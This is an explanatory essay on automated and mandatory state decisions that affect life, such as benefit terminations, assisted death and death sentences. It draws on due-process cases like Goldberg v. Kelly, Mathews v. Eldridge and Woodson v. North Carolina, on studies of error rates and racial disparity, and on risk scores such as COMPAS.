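# Life-and-death decisions by the state without human review, and the safeguards that human oversight provides

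## What is a decision without human review, and what does due process ask of it?

A decision without human review takes effect on a person before anyone with power to change it has examined that person's case. Such a decision can come from a computer program or from a printed rule that an office applies to every file alike. The absence of review matters most where a life depends on the result. Countries that permit assisted death must establish whether each person who asks for it qualifies. Criminal courts decide who goes to prison and, in some countries, who is executed. Soldiers and police officers decide whom to shoot. Welfare and health agencies decide whether to stop the income, medicine or home care that a person needs to live. Even stopping a weekly payment can threaten a life, because some recipients have no other means of support.

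Due process is the procedure a state owes a person before or after it takes life, liberty or property: notice, reasons, a hearing, an impartial decision-maker and a way to challenge the result. The phrase comes from the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, and other legal systems have similar duties under other names.

A yes-or-no decision can go wrong as a wrongful approval or a wrongful refusal, and the two seldom do equal harm. If a program approves an assisted death for someone who lacks decision-making capacity (the ability to understand, appreciate and weigh information about a particular choice and to state a decision), that person dies. If it refuses someone who qualifies, the person goes on suffering but can usually apply again. With income support, a wrongful refusal is the more harmful error because it can leave a household without food, while a wrongful approval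 costs the treasury some money. An overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a system is.

### Rules, scores and language models

In her 2008 law review article *Technological Due Process*, Danielle Keats Citron described how American agencies had come to use software as the main decision-maker where it had once only assisted officials. The simplest programs she described apply fixed rules. Programmers translate the conditions of a benefit into tables, and the software runs each applicant's facts through them. The results are consistent, but the translation can go wrong. For example, federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer under pressure might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions, and the program would then misapply the law the same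 way every time.

Other programs work with likelihoods. Data-matching software estimates whether two records describe the same person, and data-mining software looks for patterns in large databases. Both produce statistical scores, and somebody has to choose how high a score must be before the state acts. Any threshold will misclassify some people. Citron cited reports that the matching program behind the American "No Fly" list mislabelled about 1,500 air travellers a week as terrorists.

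A newer kind of automation uses a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. It can read a medical file or a claimant's letter and write a recommendation with reasons. However, it has no table of rules to inspect, a change of wording in the file may change its answer, and the reasons it gives may not match the computation that produced the recommendation. Developers can also connect the model to other software so that it sends letters or stops payments itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in such systems. The paper presents these terms as its own working vocabulary, not an established scheme, but they are useful here because a person can intervene between any two steps. For example, a model might predict that a claimant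 has recovered, recommend ending payment, make that decision and instruct the bank. A rule about which files the model may read would not control the instruction to the bank.

### Where the person stands

In decision support, a system gives a score or recommendation to a person who formally decides. Florida's benefits system, as Citron described it, left one such decision to staff. An eligibility worker telephoned the applicant, judged whether the circumstances amounted to "hardship" under the state's rules, and typed in the answer. In other cases, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it if something looks wrong. If the person does nothing, the system goes ahead.

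People who hear appeals see only the cases that someone brings to them. Citron gives the example of a federal program that matched databases to find parents who owed child support. It passed their names to state agencies, which had to start collection quickly. Wrongly identified parents could ask officials to remove the order, but some had received no notice before the state took part of their wages. Auditors come later still, when they sample finished cases, and can find a pattern that no single appeal would reveal. Colorado's state auditor, for example, found at least one error in 72 per cent of the food stamp applications it sampled.

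Lawyers call review "prior" if it ends before a decision takes effect and "retrospective" if it comes afterwards. A suspensive appeal falls between the two. The person affected must start it, but the decision does not take effect until someone has heard the appeal.

An outcome can be automatic in practice even when an organisation chart shows a person in any of these positions. Defaults are one way this happens. In 2005 Florida accepted applications for public assistance only online, and the form's fixed menu of applicants left out relatives applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled them to apply. No official refused them, and the eligibility workers could not overrule the menu. For two years Colorado's benefits website sent people who needed emergency help to a telephone line with nine options, none of which dealt with food stamps or Medicaid, the public health insurance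 for people on low incomes. People who cannot get past a menu like these have no refusal to appeal against.

Time limits have a similar effect. If a claimant has seven days to object and spends them in hospital, the case is settled by the missed deadline, without human review. The official's time matters as much. A hypothetical official who must confirm 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to confirm the recommendation but probably not to review the case.

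Agencies also issue some refusals that no employee reads. When a medical provider billed for twelve services and policy generally covered ten, some state Medicaid systems paid for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances justified the other two. A person reviewed the decision only if the provider asked. Even when a worker signs each decision, automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, may mean that the worker exercises little independent judgment. Citron concluded that fully automated systems and those that kept a human in the process had the same problems. She drew her evidence from systems that had failed publicly, so it shows that workers can sign decisions without really reviewing them, but not how often this happens.

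For these reasons, a person's presence is a poor test of whether a decision had meaningful human review. Review is meaningful when the person examining the case has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. Florida's workers lacked the authority, and the official with 72 seconds lacks the time. European data protection law similarly uses the term "solely automated decision" for decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and no meaningful human involvement.

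### *Goldberg v. Kelly* and the parts of a fair procedure

The leading U.S. case on review before a person loses a benefit is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments or were about to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, although he said he did not use drugs.

No computer played a part, and the procedure that the city adopted after the residents sued included several stages of human review. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility discussed those doubts with the recipient and then took the case to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient received a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, with a written statement in support. If that official confirmed the decision, payments stopped at once.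 The recipient could still have a full hearing before an independent state officer, and a recipient who won would receive all the withheld payments. The state was supposed to hold the hearing within ten working days of a request and decide within twelve more, but its side conceded in oral argument that it did not meet those deadlines.

The Court held this insufficient. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that stopping aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Such a person must also spend the day finding food, which leaves little energy for contesting the decision. The state replied that most people accept a termination without challenge, so holding hearings only afterwards saves money and staff time. The Court accepted that prior hearings would cost more and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible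 people in the meantime, but it gave more weight to the recipient's need. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying money that it "never has owed, and never could owe".

The majority did not demand a trial. It set out minimum requirements, each with a purpose of its own.

| Part of the procedure | What *Goldberg* required | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A timely statement of the legal and factual grounds | The person learns what to dispute and has time to prepare |
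| Oral hearing | A chance to speak to the official who decides | People who write with difficulty can put their case and respond to what seems to trouble the official |
| Confrontation | Cross-examination of adverse witnesses | Questions can expose poor memory, malice or plain mistake |
| Counsel | A lawyer, if the recipient brings one | The lawyer puts facts and issues in order; the state need not pay |
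| Reasons | A short statement of the grounds and the evidence | The official shows that the decision rests on the rules and the hearing alone |
| Impartiality | A decision-maker who took no part in the original determination | Officials do not judge their own mistakes |

The Court left the complete record and the long opinion to the later hearing, where they guide future decisions and help judges review the case. It also explained that a caseworker could not speak for the recipient because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against that person.

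*Goldberg* shows that human review alone does not satisfy due process. In New York, up to three officials could examine a file, but the procedure still failed because the person whose income was at stake could not appear before the official who made the final decision. Using a program to decide makes several of the requirements harder to meet. To give notice with reasons, an agency needs a record of which rule produced the result, and Citron reported that the Colorado and Texas benefits systems kept no such record. Cross-examination is of little use when the evidence against a person comes from code, unless an expert can explain the code. Running a disputed case through the same program again also does not provide an impartial reviewer.

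### The three factors of *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to extend *Goldberg* to disability insurance. The majority opinion, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), sets out the test that American courts apply to questions of this kind. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire, and the state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency then told him that it considered his disability over and invited further evidence. He replied that it already had enough. His payments stopped, and he sued, arguing that he was entitled to a hearing first.

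Justice Powell wrote that a court must consider three factors: the private interest that the official action affects; the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of any added safeguard; and the government's interest, including the money and administrative work the safeguard would require.

On the private interest, the Court reasoned that eligibility for disability insurance does not depend on poverty, so a worker who loses it may have savings, a spouse's earnings or welfare to fall back on. A worker who won on appeal would also receive all the missed payments. On the risk of error, the Court thought that doctors' reports are easier to judge on paper than a person's honesty is, and Eldridge could read his file and reply in writing. On the government's interest, it expected nearly everyone to demand a hearing if payments continued until one took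 place, and it noted that the cost might come out of the funds for deserving claimants. The Court concluded that no hearing was necessary before payments stopped.

Two of these steps are weaker than the rest. The Court acknowledged that claimants waited more than a year between losing payments and getting a decision after a hearing, and that the hardship could be significant. It also saw sharply different error rates. When claimants appealed reconsidered decisions, 58.6 per cent were reversed, but the overall reversal rate was 3.3 per cent by another count. The gap depends largely on how one counts people who never appeal, some of whom had no case, while others may have given up. The Court called such statistics relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at every stage.

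This reasoning depends heavily on back pay. Powell wrote in the same opinion that a claim to a hearing beforehand rests on the proposition that a later hearing cannot give full relief. Where later relief is complete, review after the fact may be enough.

### Two invented decisions

Made-up numbers, which the Court did not use, make the point clearer. A city gives some commuters a travel discount worth 40 dollars a month, and a program withdraws it when records show that the holder has moved away. In an imaginary country, a second program approves requests for assisted death when records show a terminal illness. Each program handles 1,000 cases a year and gets ten wrong because it confuses two people with similar names. In both programs, an official could check each file beforehand at a cost of 200 dollars and would catch eight of the ten errors.

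For the travel discount, the check costs 200,000 dollars a year. If the city would otherwise take three months to correct the mistake, the check saves eight people 120 dollars each, or 960 dollars in all, which the city can repay anyway. The third factor of *Mathews* therefore outweighs the first, and a good complaints office is the sensible safeguard. For assisted death, a complaints office prevents no wrongful deaths, while the same 200,000 dollars spent on the check prevents eight, at 25,000 dollars each.

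An error that kills differs from one that takes money both in the size of the loss and in how much of it later review can repair. Let *p* be the chance of error, *c* the share of errors that a prior check catches, *L* the loss from an error, and *r* the share of that loss which later review would repair. The value of checking one case beforehand is then *p* × *c* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, which can be weighed against the cost of the check. *r* depends on whether later review finds the error and whether anything can undo the loss. With money, an agency can raise *r* by answering complaints faster and paying interest. After a death, *r* is zero however accurate the appeal body is, so a safeguard can help the person concerned only before the decision takes effect. Later review can still lead to punishment, compensation for relatives and protection for future patients.

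In this kind of calculation, if a check were expensive enough, its cost would outweigh even a life. The *Mathews* opinion offers some protection against that result. Powell wrote that financial cost alone does not control the outcome, and that the state must hold some form of hearing before it finally deprives a person of property. Eldridge's loss was temporary while his case was open. Death is final at once, so if the rule for property extends to life, as it surely must, the hearing has to come before the decision is carried out.

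An appeal that suspends the decision can sometimes replace a prior hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Goldberg* that a state which keeps paying until the full hearing need not hold a preliminary one. But an appeal protects people only if someone brings it. In the assisted-death example, the patient asked for the approval and will not contest it. An appeal would therefore correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, which are the fatal errors, so the check has to happen without anyone requesting it.

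Prior review can also harm the people it delays. A patient who qualifies may wait in pain, or lose capacity before the review ends. American law has also long allowed officials to act first and hold a hearing later when the public faces harm. One precedent cited in *Goldberg* concerned Chicago's seizure of food unfit to eat. But officials may usually do this only when the private interest at stake is reasonably deemed less important than the public one, which is hard to say of someone's life.

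### Where the worry about automated government came from

Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, trace concern about machine-made judgments to 1971, when the legal scholar Laurence Tribe criticised "trial by mathematics". Tribe feared that formulas would impress juries that could not examine them. About twenty years later, Paul Schwartz drew on studies of family aid and child welfare to argue that the apparent precision of computer output made human judgment seem less necessary.

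Citron's 2008 article put this worry in legal terms. American agencies traditionally make general rules after inviting public comment, and decide individual cases after notice and a hearing. A program does both at once, often without either set of safeguards. When a programmer misstates a condition, the mistake works as a new rule that nobody published or debated. Colorado's benefits system acquired more than 900 such rules in under three years.

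She also argued that the *Mathews* test fits software badly. The test weighs the cost of a safeguard against its value in cases like the one before the court, and assumes that the cost recurs with every hearing. But examining a program is a one-time expense that benefits everyone the program affects. If an expert charges 100,000 dollars to find a faulty rule and one claimant stands to lose 2,000, a court will probably refuse the expense. But if the rule has harmed 1,000 claimants by the same amount, two million dollars are at stake. She therefore proposed a "technological due process" that would supplement individual hearings with systematic quality control of the code and have agencies ask at the outset whether a decision suits automation or needs human discretion.

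In the later article, Calo and Citron turned from procedure to the legitimacy of the agencies themselves. Legislatures give agencies power because agencies are supposed to be expert and flexible. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of home-care needs with an algorithm, and officials later admitted in court that they did not know how it worked. Their admission suggests that there may be a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because the system's behaviour was outside everyone's knowledge or control. For Calo and Citron, it also weakens the case for giving the agency power at all. They do not want to abolish agencies or keep technology from them. They acknowledge that their argument makes a leap, because the theory concerns federal agencies and most of their examples come from the states.

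Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people judge power by whether they can follow the reasons for a decision and get a second look, and that even an accurate decision seems arbitrary without these. The claim is about what people accept and draws largely on research on procedural fairness. It does not show that a second look makes decisions more accurate, but it does mean that a lower error rate would not remove every reason for review. Where nobody can explain each output, Abiri suggests published principles for the system as a whole, short letters of reasons for serious decisions, and a reliable way to challenge decisions.

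### What states are known to do

American states have let software end or reduce support that people live on. Citron wrote in 2008 that automated systems often terminated Medicaid, food stamps and other welfare benefits without a human decision. Her examples and those she collected with Calo also include air travel, child support, unemployment benefits, teacher evaluations and risk scores for criminal defendants.

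None of those examples involves software alone approving an assisted death or passing a death sentence. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, because both articles concern American administration, the later one dates from 2020, and neither focuses on assisted dying or capital trials. Ruling such cases out firmly would require a survey of every country that permits either practice, including its unpublished procedures, and neither article includes one. On this evidence, such decisions by software alone remain hypothetical, although people have lost home care because of a computer program.

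## How does the law of punishment treat sentences set by rule or by score?

Legislatures were setting death sentences by rule long before computers existed. Under a mandatory death sentence, a judge or jury decides whether the defendant committed the crime, but the statute fixes the punishment, so nobody with the power to choose another sentence considers whether this particular person should die. Every state had mandatory death sentences for some crimes in 1791, when the United States adopted the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments.

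### *Woodson v. North Carolina*

In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), five U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to set aside two death sentences that a state statute had made automatic. Four men had robbed a convenience store, and the cashier died. James Woodson, who had been drinking heavily, stayed in the car as a lookout. According to the prosecution's evidence, another of the four, Luby Waxton, had hit him and threatened to kill him to make him come along. Leonard Tucker went into the store with Waxton and carried out the money. The prosecutor let Tucker plead guilty to lesser crimes, for which he received at most 30 years, but refused the same plea from Waxton. Woodson refused to plead guilty because he said he had acted under threat. State law required death for every first-degree murder, including any killing during a robbery, so the jury could not choose a lesser sentence, but the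 prosecutor could still choose the charges. As a result, Woodson was sentenced to death and Tucker was not.

North Carolina had adopted the rule in response to *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the Court struck down death penalty laws that let juries choose between life and death without any standards. The state reasoned that removing the choice would solve this problem. Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens gave three reasons for rejecting this solution. Justices Brennan and Marshall, who considered all capital punishment unconstitutional, cast the other two votes against the rule.

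The first reason was historical. American jurors had often refused to convict people who were plainly guilty, because a conviction meant death. States responded by shortening the list of capital crimes and dividing murder into degrees. Beginning with Tennessee in 1838, they let juries choose the sentence. By 1963 only a few little-used statutes still made death automatic. In the District of Columbia, one of the last places to change, juries convicted in only 12 of 60 first-degree murder trials between July 1953 and February 1960. According to a former prosecutor's data, this was well below the usual conviction rate for other crimes.

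The second reason followed from the first. If jurors who think death too harsh acquit the defendant or convict of a lesser crime, then a mandatory statute has "simply papered over the problem of unguided and unchecked jury discretion". The jurors still choose who lives, but they do so without standards or published reasons, and no appeal court can review their choice.

The third reason was that a court must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before it imposes a death sentence. The three justices wrote that death differs in kind from a long prison term, so the need for a reliable decision is greater. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Subject of famous Supreme Court decision has made a new life*, Woodson's jury had no chance to weigh his peripheral role.

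Justice Rehnquist's dissent was strongest on the history. He argued that conviction required a unanimous jury, so a single stubborn juror could block it, and such cases did not show what society thought. He added that many people had supported jury discretion because they wanted more guilty defendants convicted, and had no objection to automatic death sentences as such. The three justices replied that an acquittal also needed twelve votes, and that courts regularly kept people with moral objections to the death penalty off capital juries. Their reply covers acquittals but not trials that ended without a verdict. Rehnquist's second point weakens the claim that Americans had rejected mandatory death sentences as cruel. But it supports the claim that such statutes lead jurors to weigh the punishment when deciding guilt, because critics who wanted more convictions complained of this effect.

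Two years later, in *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a statute that left judges a little discretion. Sandra Lockett drove the getaway car in a robbery that ended in a killing. Ohio allowed only three mitigating factors: that the victim had induced the crime, that the offender had acted under duress or strong provocation, or that a mental disorder or deficiency had caused the crime. If none applied, death was mandatory. The Court held that this list was too short, because a sentencer who cannot weigh other facts about the offender might impose death when those facts call for mercy. Justice Powell applied the same principle in *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), where a trial judge had refused, as a matter of law, to consider the defendant's unhappy upbringing and emotional disturbance.

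*Lockett* bears directly on computer programs because their designers must choose the factors in advance, however many a program can handle. Ohio's list failed because nobody could add to it when an unforeseen fact appeared. But in *Woodson*, the three justices described individual sentencing outside capital cases as enlightened policy, not a constitutional requirement. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Court accordingly upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing more than 650 grams of cocaine.

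### How courts elsewhere reached the same result

The *Woodson* opinion left open whether a state could keep a mandatory death sentence for a very narrow group, such as prisoners who commit murder while serving life. India had such a law in Section 303 of its Penal Code, which required death for life convicts who committed murder, on the view that a further prison sentence would mean nothing to them. In *Mithu v. State of Punjab*, Chief Justice Chandrachud (1983) held the section void under the constitutional guarantees of equality and of life and personal liberty. He saw no good reason to assume that murders by life convicts are always worse than other murders. He also objected that the section made the sentencing hearing pointless, because nothing the prisoner said could change the result. The US Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about life prisoners in *Sumner v. Shuman* (1987).

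In *Reyes v. The Queen* (2002), the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, considered a mandatory death sentence from Belize. Patrick Reyes had shot two neighbours, and the law of Belize required death for murder by shooting. Lord Bingham wrote that refusing an offender any chance to argue that death would be disproportionate treats him as no human being should be treated. Belize pointed out that an advisory council could recommend mercy. Lord Bingham answered that choosing a sentence is a task for a court, and that the possibility of mercy from the executive did not make up for denying the court that choice.

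Kenyan judges used to hear pleas in mitigation and then impose death, the only sentence the law allowed for murder. In *Muruatetu v. Republic* (2017), Kenya's Supreme Court held that this denied defendants a fair trial, because sentencing is part of the trial and the hearing could not affect the sentence. The court left the death penalty itself in place, and in 2021 it explained that its ruling covered only murder.

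The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, takes the same position in its General Comment 36. As quoted in Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026), the Committee calls mandatory death sentences "arbitrary in nature" when courts have no discretion over the offence or the particular offender. It also considers a right to seek pardon an inadequate substitute for a judge's discretion. General comments carry weight as interpretations of the treaty, but the Committee cannot compel a state to follow them.

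In these rulings, the courts relied on different constitutional texts but found the same flaw in mandatory sentences. Even if a defendant has had a careful trial with good lawyers and an honest jury, the court has never considered whether the punishment fits that defendant.

### Where mandatory death sentences remain or have returned

Amnesty International recorded mandatory death sentences in seven countries in 2025: Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Trinidad and Tobago, and Yemen. The list is probably incomplete because several governments hide or restrict information about capital cases.

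Singapore's drug law comes close to setting sentences by measurement. Trafficking more than 15 grams of pure heroin is punished by death, unless the offender was only a courier and either had an abnormality of mind or holds a prosecutor's certificate of substantive help to the authorities. Prosecutors there have often charged people with trafficking just under 15 grams, which spares them the death penalty. As in North Carolina, the fixed rule shifts much of the judge's power to the prosecutor. Amnesty International counted 17 executions in Singapore in 2025, 15 of them for drug offences.

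Trinidad and Tobago still has a mandatory death sentence for murder because its constitution protects laws that predate independence. The Privy Council accepted this in 2022, although it had condemned the same kind of sentence in *Reyes*. An older Privy Council ruling prevents the execution of anyone who has waited more than five years, and Amnesty International found that it protected 20 of the 38 people on death row. Barbados ended its mandatory death sentence in 2018 and has been resentencing prisoners since. In October 2025, a court there gave one man 1,859 days in prison after allowing for time served and the delay in his case. Malaysia gave its judges discretion in 2023.

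Other legislatures have instead moved toward mandatory death sentences. In Nigeria, senators received a bill in 2025 that would class kidnapping as terrorism and make the death penalty mandatory for it. Florida enacted a mandatory death sentence for a different group of defendants the same year. Under the Florida law, a court "shall sentence" to death any defendant who is in the country unlawfully and is guilty of a capital felony (Florida Senate, *Sentence of death for capital offense committed by unauthorized alien*, 2025). The Senate passed the bill by 25 votes to 11 and the House by 85 to 29, and the governor signed it on 13 February 2025 (Florida Senate, *SB 4-C*, 2025).

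The Equal Justice Initiative's *Florida Lawmakers Pass Mandatory Death Penalty Bill* compares an earlier version of the Florida provision to the statute that failed in *Woodson*. Stephen Harper, who founded a centre for capital defence at Florida International University, told the Miami Herald that mandatory death sentences are unconstitutional. Both appear to be right under current law. Florida could not defend the provision by arguing that its category is narrow, because *Sumner* rejected mandatory death sentences even for murderers already serving life, and immigration status is weaker evidence of blame than a record of murder. The Supreme Court would have to change its case law for a sentence under this section to stand.

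Israel's new law, which parliament passed on 30 March 2026 by 62 votes to 48, is harder to classify. According to i24NEWS's *Israeli Knesset passes death penalty for West Bank terrorists bill* (2026), a military court in the West Bank must sentence to death a non-resident of Israel who intentionally kills someone in an act of terrorism, unless the court identifies special circumstances that justify life imprisonment. The judges need not be unanimous, the prosecution need not have asked for death, and the military commander may not pardon the prisoner or commute the sentence. The execution is to take place within 90 days after the sentence becomes final, although the prime minister can ask for a delay of up to 180 days. The ordinary criminal law now lets courts choose between death and life imprisonment for killings meant to negate the existence of the state.

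The military rule makes death the default sentence but allows an exception, so the judges keep some discretion. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court leaves Israel’s new death penalty framework in force for now* explains that a court that chooses life imprisonment must record its reasons, so the burden of justification falls on the decision to spare someone. The law has also removed two human checks, unanimity and clemency, from cases where a mistake would be fatal. In the version described in The Media Line's *Israel’s Death Penalty Law for West Bank Terror Convictions Takes Effect* (2026), a death sentence also requires proof that the attacker meant to negate the existence of Israel or the authority of its military commander. Some observers think this will be difficult to prove, in which case many defendants would receive life imprisonment.

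Military prosecutors brought the first case under the rule on 30 November 2026 against Qadri Samara, whom they accuse of shooting an Israeli man in September at a spring. The next day Justice Yechiel Kasher of the High Court declined to suspend the law immediately and gave the authorities 14 days to respond. Rights groups had argued that the threat of a death sentence already affects how defendants conduct their cases, including whether they admit anything or negotiate a plea. They also object that the provision excludes Israelis and Israeli residents. The main hearing is set for 17 January 2027, according to the Jerusalem Post.

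### Checks between sentence and execution

An execution is irreversible, but it usually takes place years after sentencing, which leaves time for further review. Appeals are the main check, and two later checks address different issues.

One of these is whether the prisoner is mentally fit for execution. In *Ford v. Wainwright* (1986), the Court held that the Eighth Amendment forbids executing a person who is insane. Alvin Ford had developed severe delusions on Florida's death row. The governor sent three psychiatrists, who interviewed him together for about half an hour. The governor, whose staff had prosecuted Ford, then made the decision alone and signed the death warrant without explanation. Ford's lawyers had no assured way to present their own evidence or question the psychiatrists. Although three experts and a governor had considered the case, the procedure failed for much the same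 reason as New York's in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

In *Panetti v. Quarterman* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a prisoner's knowledge of the official reason for his execution is not enough if delusions prevent him from rationally understanding it. Scott Panetti, who had schizophrenia, knew that he had killed his wife's parents and that Texas gave this as the reason for his execution, but he believed the state really wanted to stop him preaching. In 2023, a federal judge found him incompetent to be executed. No fact recorded at his trial could have settled that question, because it concerned his state of mind at the time of execution.

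Clemency, the power of a governor, president or board to reduce or cancel a sentence, has hardly any legal standards. In *Ohio Adult Parole Authority v. Woodard* (1998), a prisoner complained that he had received only a few days' notice of his clemency interview and had no right to have his lawyer there. Chief Justice Rehnquist and three colleagues regarded clemency as an act of grace to which due process did not apply. Justice O'Connor and three others thought that some minimal safeguards applied because the prisoner still had an interest in his life. She wrote that a court might intervene if an official flipped a coin to decide whether to grant clemency. Justice Stevens agreed that due process applied, so five justices supported at least minimal safeguards. Eight of the nine nevertheless found Ohio's procedure acceptable.

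The coin in O'Connor's example has no prejudice and gives every applicant the same chance, which are virtues that people also claim for machines. Its defect is that nothing about the applicant can affect the result. A risk score does respond to some facts about a person, so her example does not settle whether an official could lawfully grant or refuse clemency by score alone.

In practice, clemency depends on who holds office. President Biden commuted 37 of the 40 federal death sentences in late 2024. In 2025 Governor Kay Ivey of Alabama spared Rocky Myers. Amnesty International describes this as the second grant of clemency to a death row prisoner in that state since 1976.

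### What the checks catch and what they miss

In *A Broken System* (2000), James Liebman, Jeffrey Fagan and Valerie West counted how often American courts overturned death sentences between 1973 and 1995. State courts found serious error in 47 per cent of the sentences they reviewed, and federal courts then found it in 40 per cent of those that had survived. Of every 100 sentences, 53 would therefore pass the state courts and about 32 would also pass the federal courts, an overall error rate of 68 per cent. Where prisoners won reversals in later state proceedings and the researchers could trace the outcome, 82 per cent ended with a sentence less than death, and 7 per cent were found not guilty.

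The 68 per cent figure shows that a system without review would have executed many people whose sentences the courts later judged unlawful. But it combines stages that reviewed different groups of cases, so it does not follow one set of prisoners from trial to execution. As the critics Barry Latzer and James Cauthen pointed out, many of the legal errors it counts concerned the sentence and cast no doubt on guilt. A high reversal rate can mean that trials are bad, that appeal courts are strict, or both. Congress also restricted federal review in 1996, so the figure does not measure today's rate.

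Wrongful convictions are harder to count, because nobody has a list of innocent prisoners. Samuel Gross, Barbara O'Brien, Chen Hu and colleagues (2014) used a method from medicine to estimate their frequency in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*. Of 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004, 117, or 1.6 per cent, had been exonerated and released. But lawyers and courts work hardest on a case while the prisoner faces execution, and they often stop when the sentence is changed to life. About 36 per cent of the group had been resentenced in this way and remained in prison.

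The researchers therefore counted each person only for as long as the threat of execution lasted, as medical trials do with patients who leave early. They then estimated what share would have been exonerated if everyone had remained under that threat. Their estimate was 4.1 per cent, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. That is roughly 300 people in the whole group, compared with the 117 whom the courts had cleared.

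The estimate assumes that exoneration is a good sign of innocence and that people who left death row were at least as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. The second assumption is plausible, since doubts about guilt are one reason for replacing a death sentence with life imprisonment. If it holds, 4.1 per cent is too low. The study could not determine how many innocent people had been executed.

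Together, the two studies suggest that review catches many procedural errors but misses a large share of factual ones. Appeal courts mostly check whether the trial followed the law and seldom re-examine the evidence. For a similar reason, British courts upheld convictions of sub-postmasters that were based on faulty accounting software called Horizon.

### The case against discretion

Everything so far favours giving somebody the power to look at the individual, but there is evidence against it in how people use that power. David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth studied more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. Courts had imposed death in 11 per cent of the cases with white victims and 1 per cent of those with Black victims. After the researchers adjusted for 39 factors other than race, such as whether the killing accompanied a robbery, the odds of a death sentence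 were still 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

Odds are easy to misread. If a case with a Black victim has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a death sentence, the odds are 1 to 9. For a similar case with a white victim, the odds are 4.3 times as high, or 4.3 to 9, which is a chance of about 32 per cent. The same ratio changes the chance much less when it is already close to zero or to certainty, and the Baldus team did find the strongest effect in the middle range, where the facts left the decision open.

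Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, took this study to the Court. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court ruled against him five to four. Justice Powell's majority opinion assumed for the sake of argument that the statistics were valid, but held that McCleskey had to prove that someone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, which a statewide pattern could not show. Powell added that discretion also produces mercy, and that accepting McCleskey's argument would open every kind of sentence to challenge. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that this worry about further challenges sounded like a fear of too much justice. After retiring, Powell told his biographer that he would change his vote.

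The study is good evidence that deciding each case individually can produce unequal treatment, and *McCleskey* left prisoners with almost no way to correct a bias that shows only across many cases. A program's designers could at least test its results on thousands of cases before anyone used it. But mandatory sentences would not have solved the problem in Georgia. Prosecutors there sought death in 70 per cent of cases with a Black defendant and a white victim, and in 15 per cent of cases where both were Black. Mandatory sentences would not have changed those choices, and they would have removed the jury's power to correct them.

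The Court has never fully reconciled *Furman*'s requirement of consistency between cases with *Lockett*'s requirement that sentencers consider anything that makes a case different. Justice Scalia called the two requirements incompatible in 1990 and said he would stop enforcing the second. Justice Blackmun agreed in 1994 that they conflicted and concluded that the death penalty could not be administered fairly.

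### What a risk score computes

Prison sentences offer more room for compromise between rule and judgement. Since 1987 American federal judges have used a table that sets a sentencing range by 43 levels of offence and six categories of criminal record. At level 20, the range is 33 to 41 months for a person with little or no record and 70 to 87 months for someone in the highest category. Since *United States v. Booker* (2005), judges must consult the table but may depart from it.

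Unlike that table, which measures what a person has done, a risk score estimates what the person will do. Its designers take records of people released in the past, find which facts were associated with a later arrest or missed court date, and assign points to each. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use when deciding on bail, has nine factors, including age, pending charges, previous convictions and previous failures to appear. The total places a defendant in a group. A score might mean that 60 of every 100 people with similar records were arrested again, but a judge cannot tell from the score which 60.

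Suppose a risk score is used on two groups of 1,000 people and works equally well in both by two reasonable standards. In each group, it marks as high-risk 60 per cent of the people who are later rearrested, and 60 per cent of the people it marks as high-risk are later rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later rearrested | 400 | 200 |
| Rearrested and marked high-risk | 240 | 120 |
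| Not rearrested but marked high-risk (false positives) | 160 | 80 |
| Share of high-risk marks that were wrong | 40% | 40% |
| Share of people not rearrested whom the score marked high-risk | 27% (160 of 600) | 10% (80 of 800) |

A person in Group A who would not have been rearrested is nearly three times as likely to be marked high-risk as a similar person in Group B. The difference arises only because more people in Group A were rearrested. Adjusting the score to equalise the last row would make one of the rows above it unequal, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. If police patrol one group's streets more heavily, some of the gap in the first row reflects the patrols.

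COMPAS is a commercial risk score used in several American states. ProPublica reported in 2016 that in Broward County, Florida, it had wrongly marked as higher-risk about 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend, against 23 per cent of white defendants who did not. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and both claims were largely correct.

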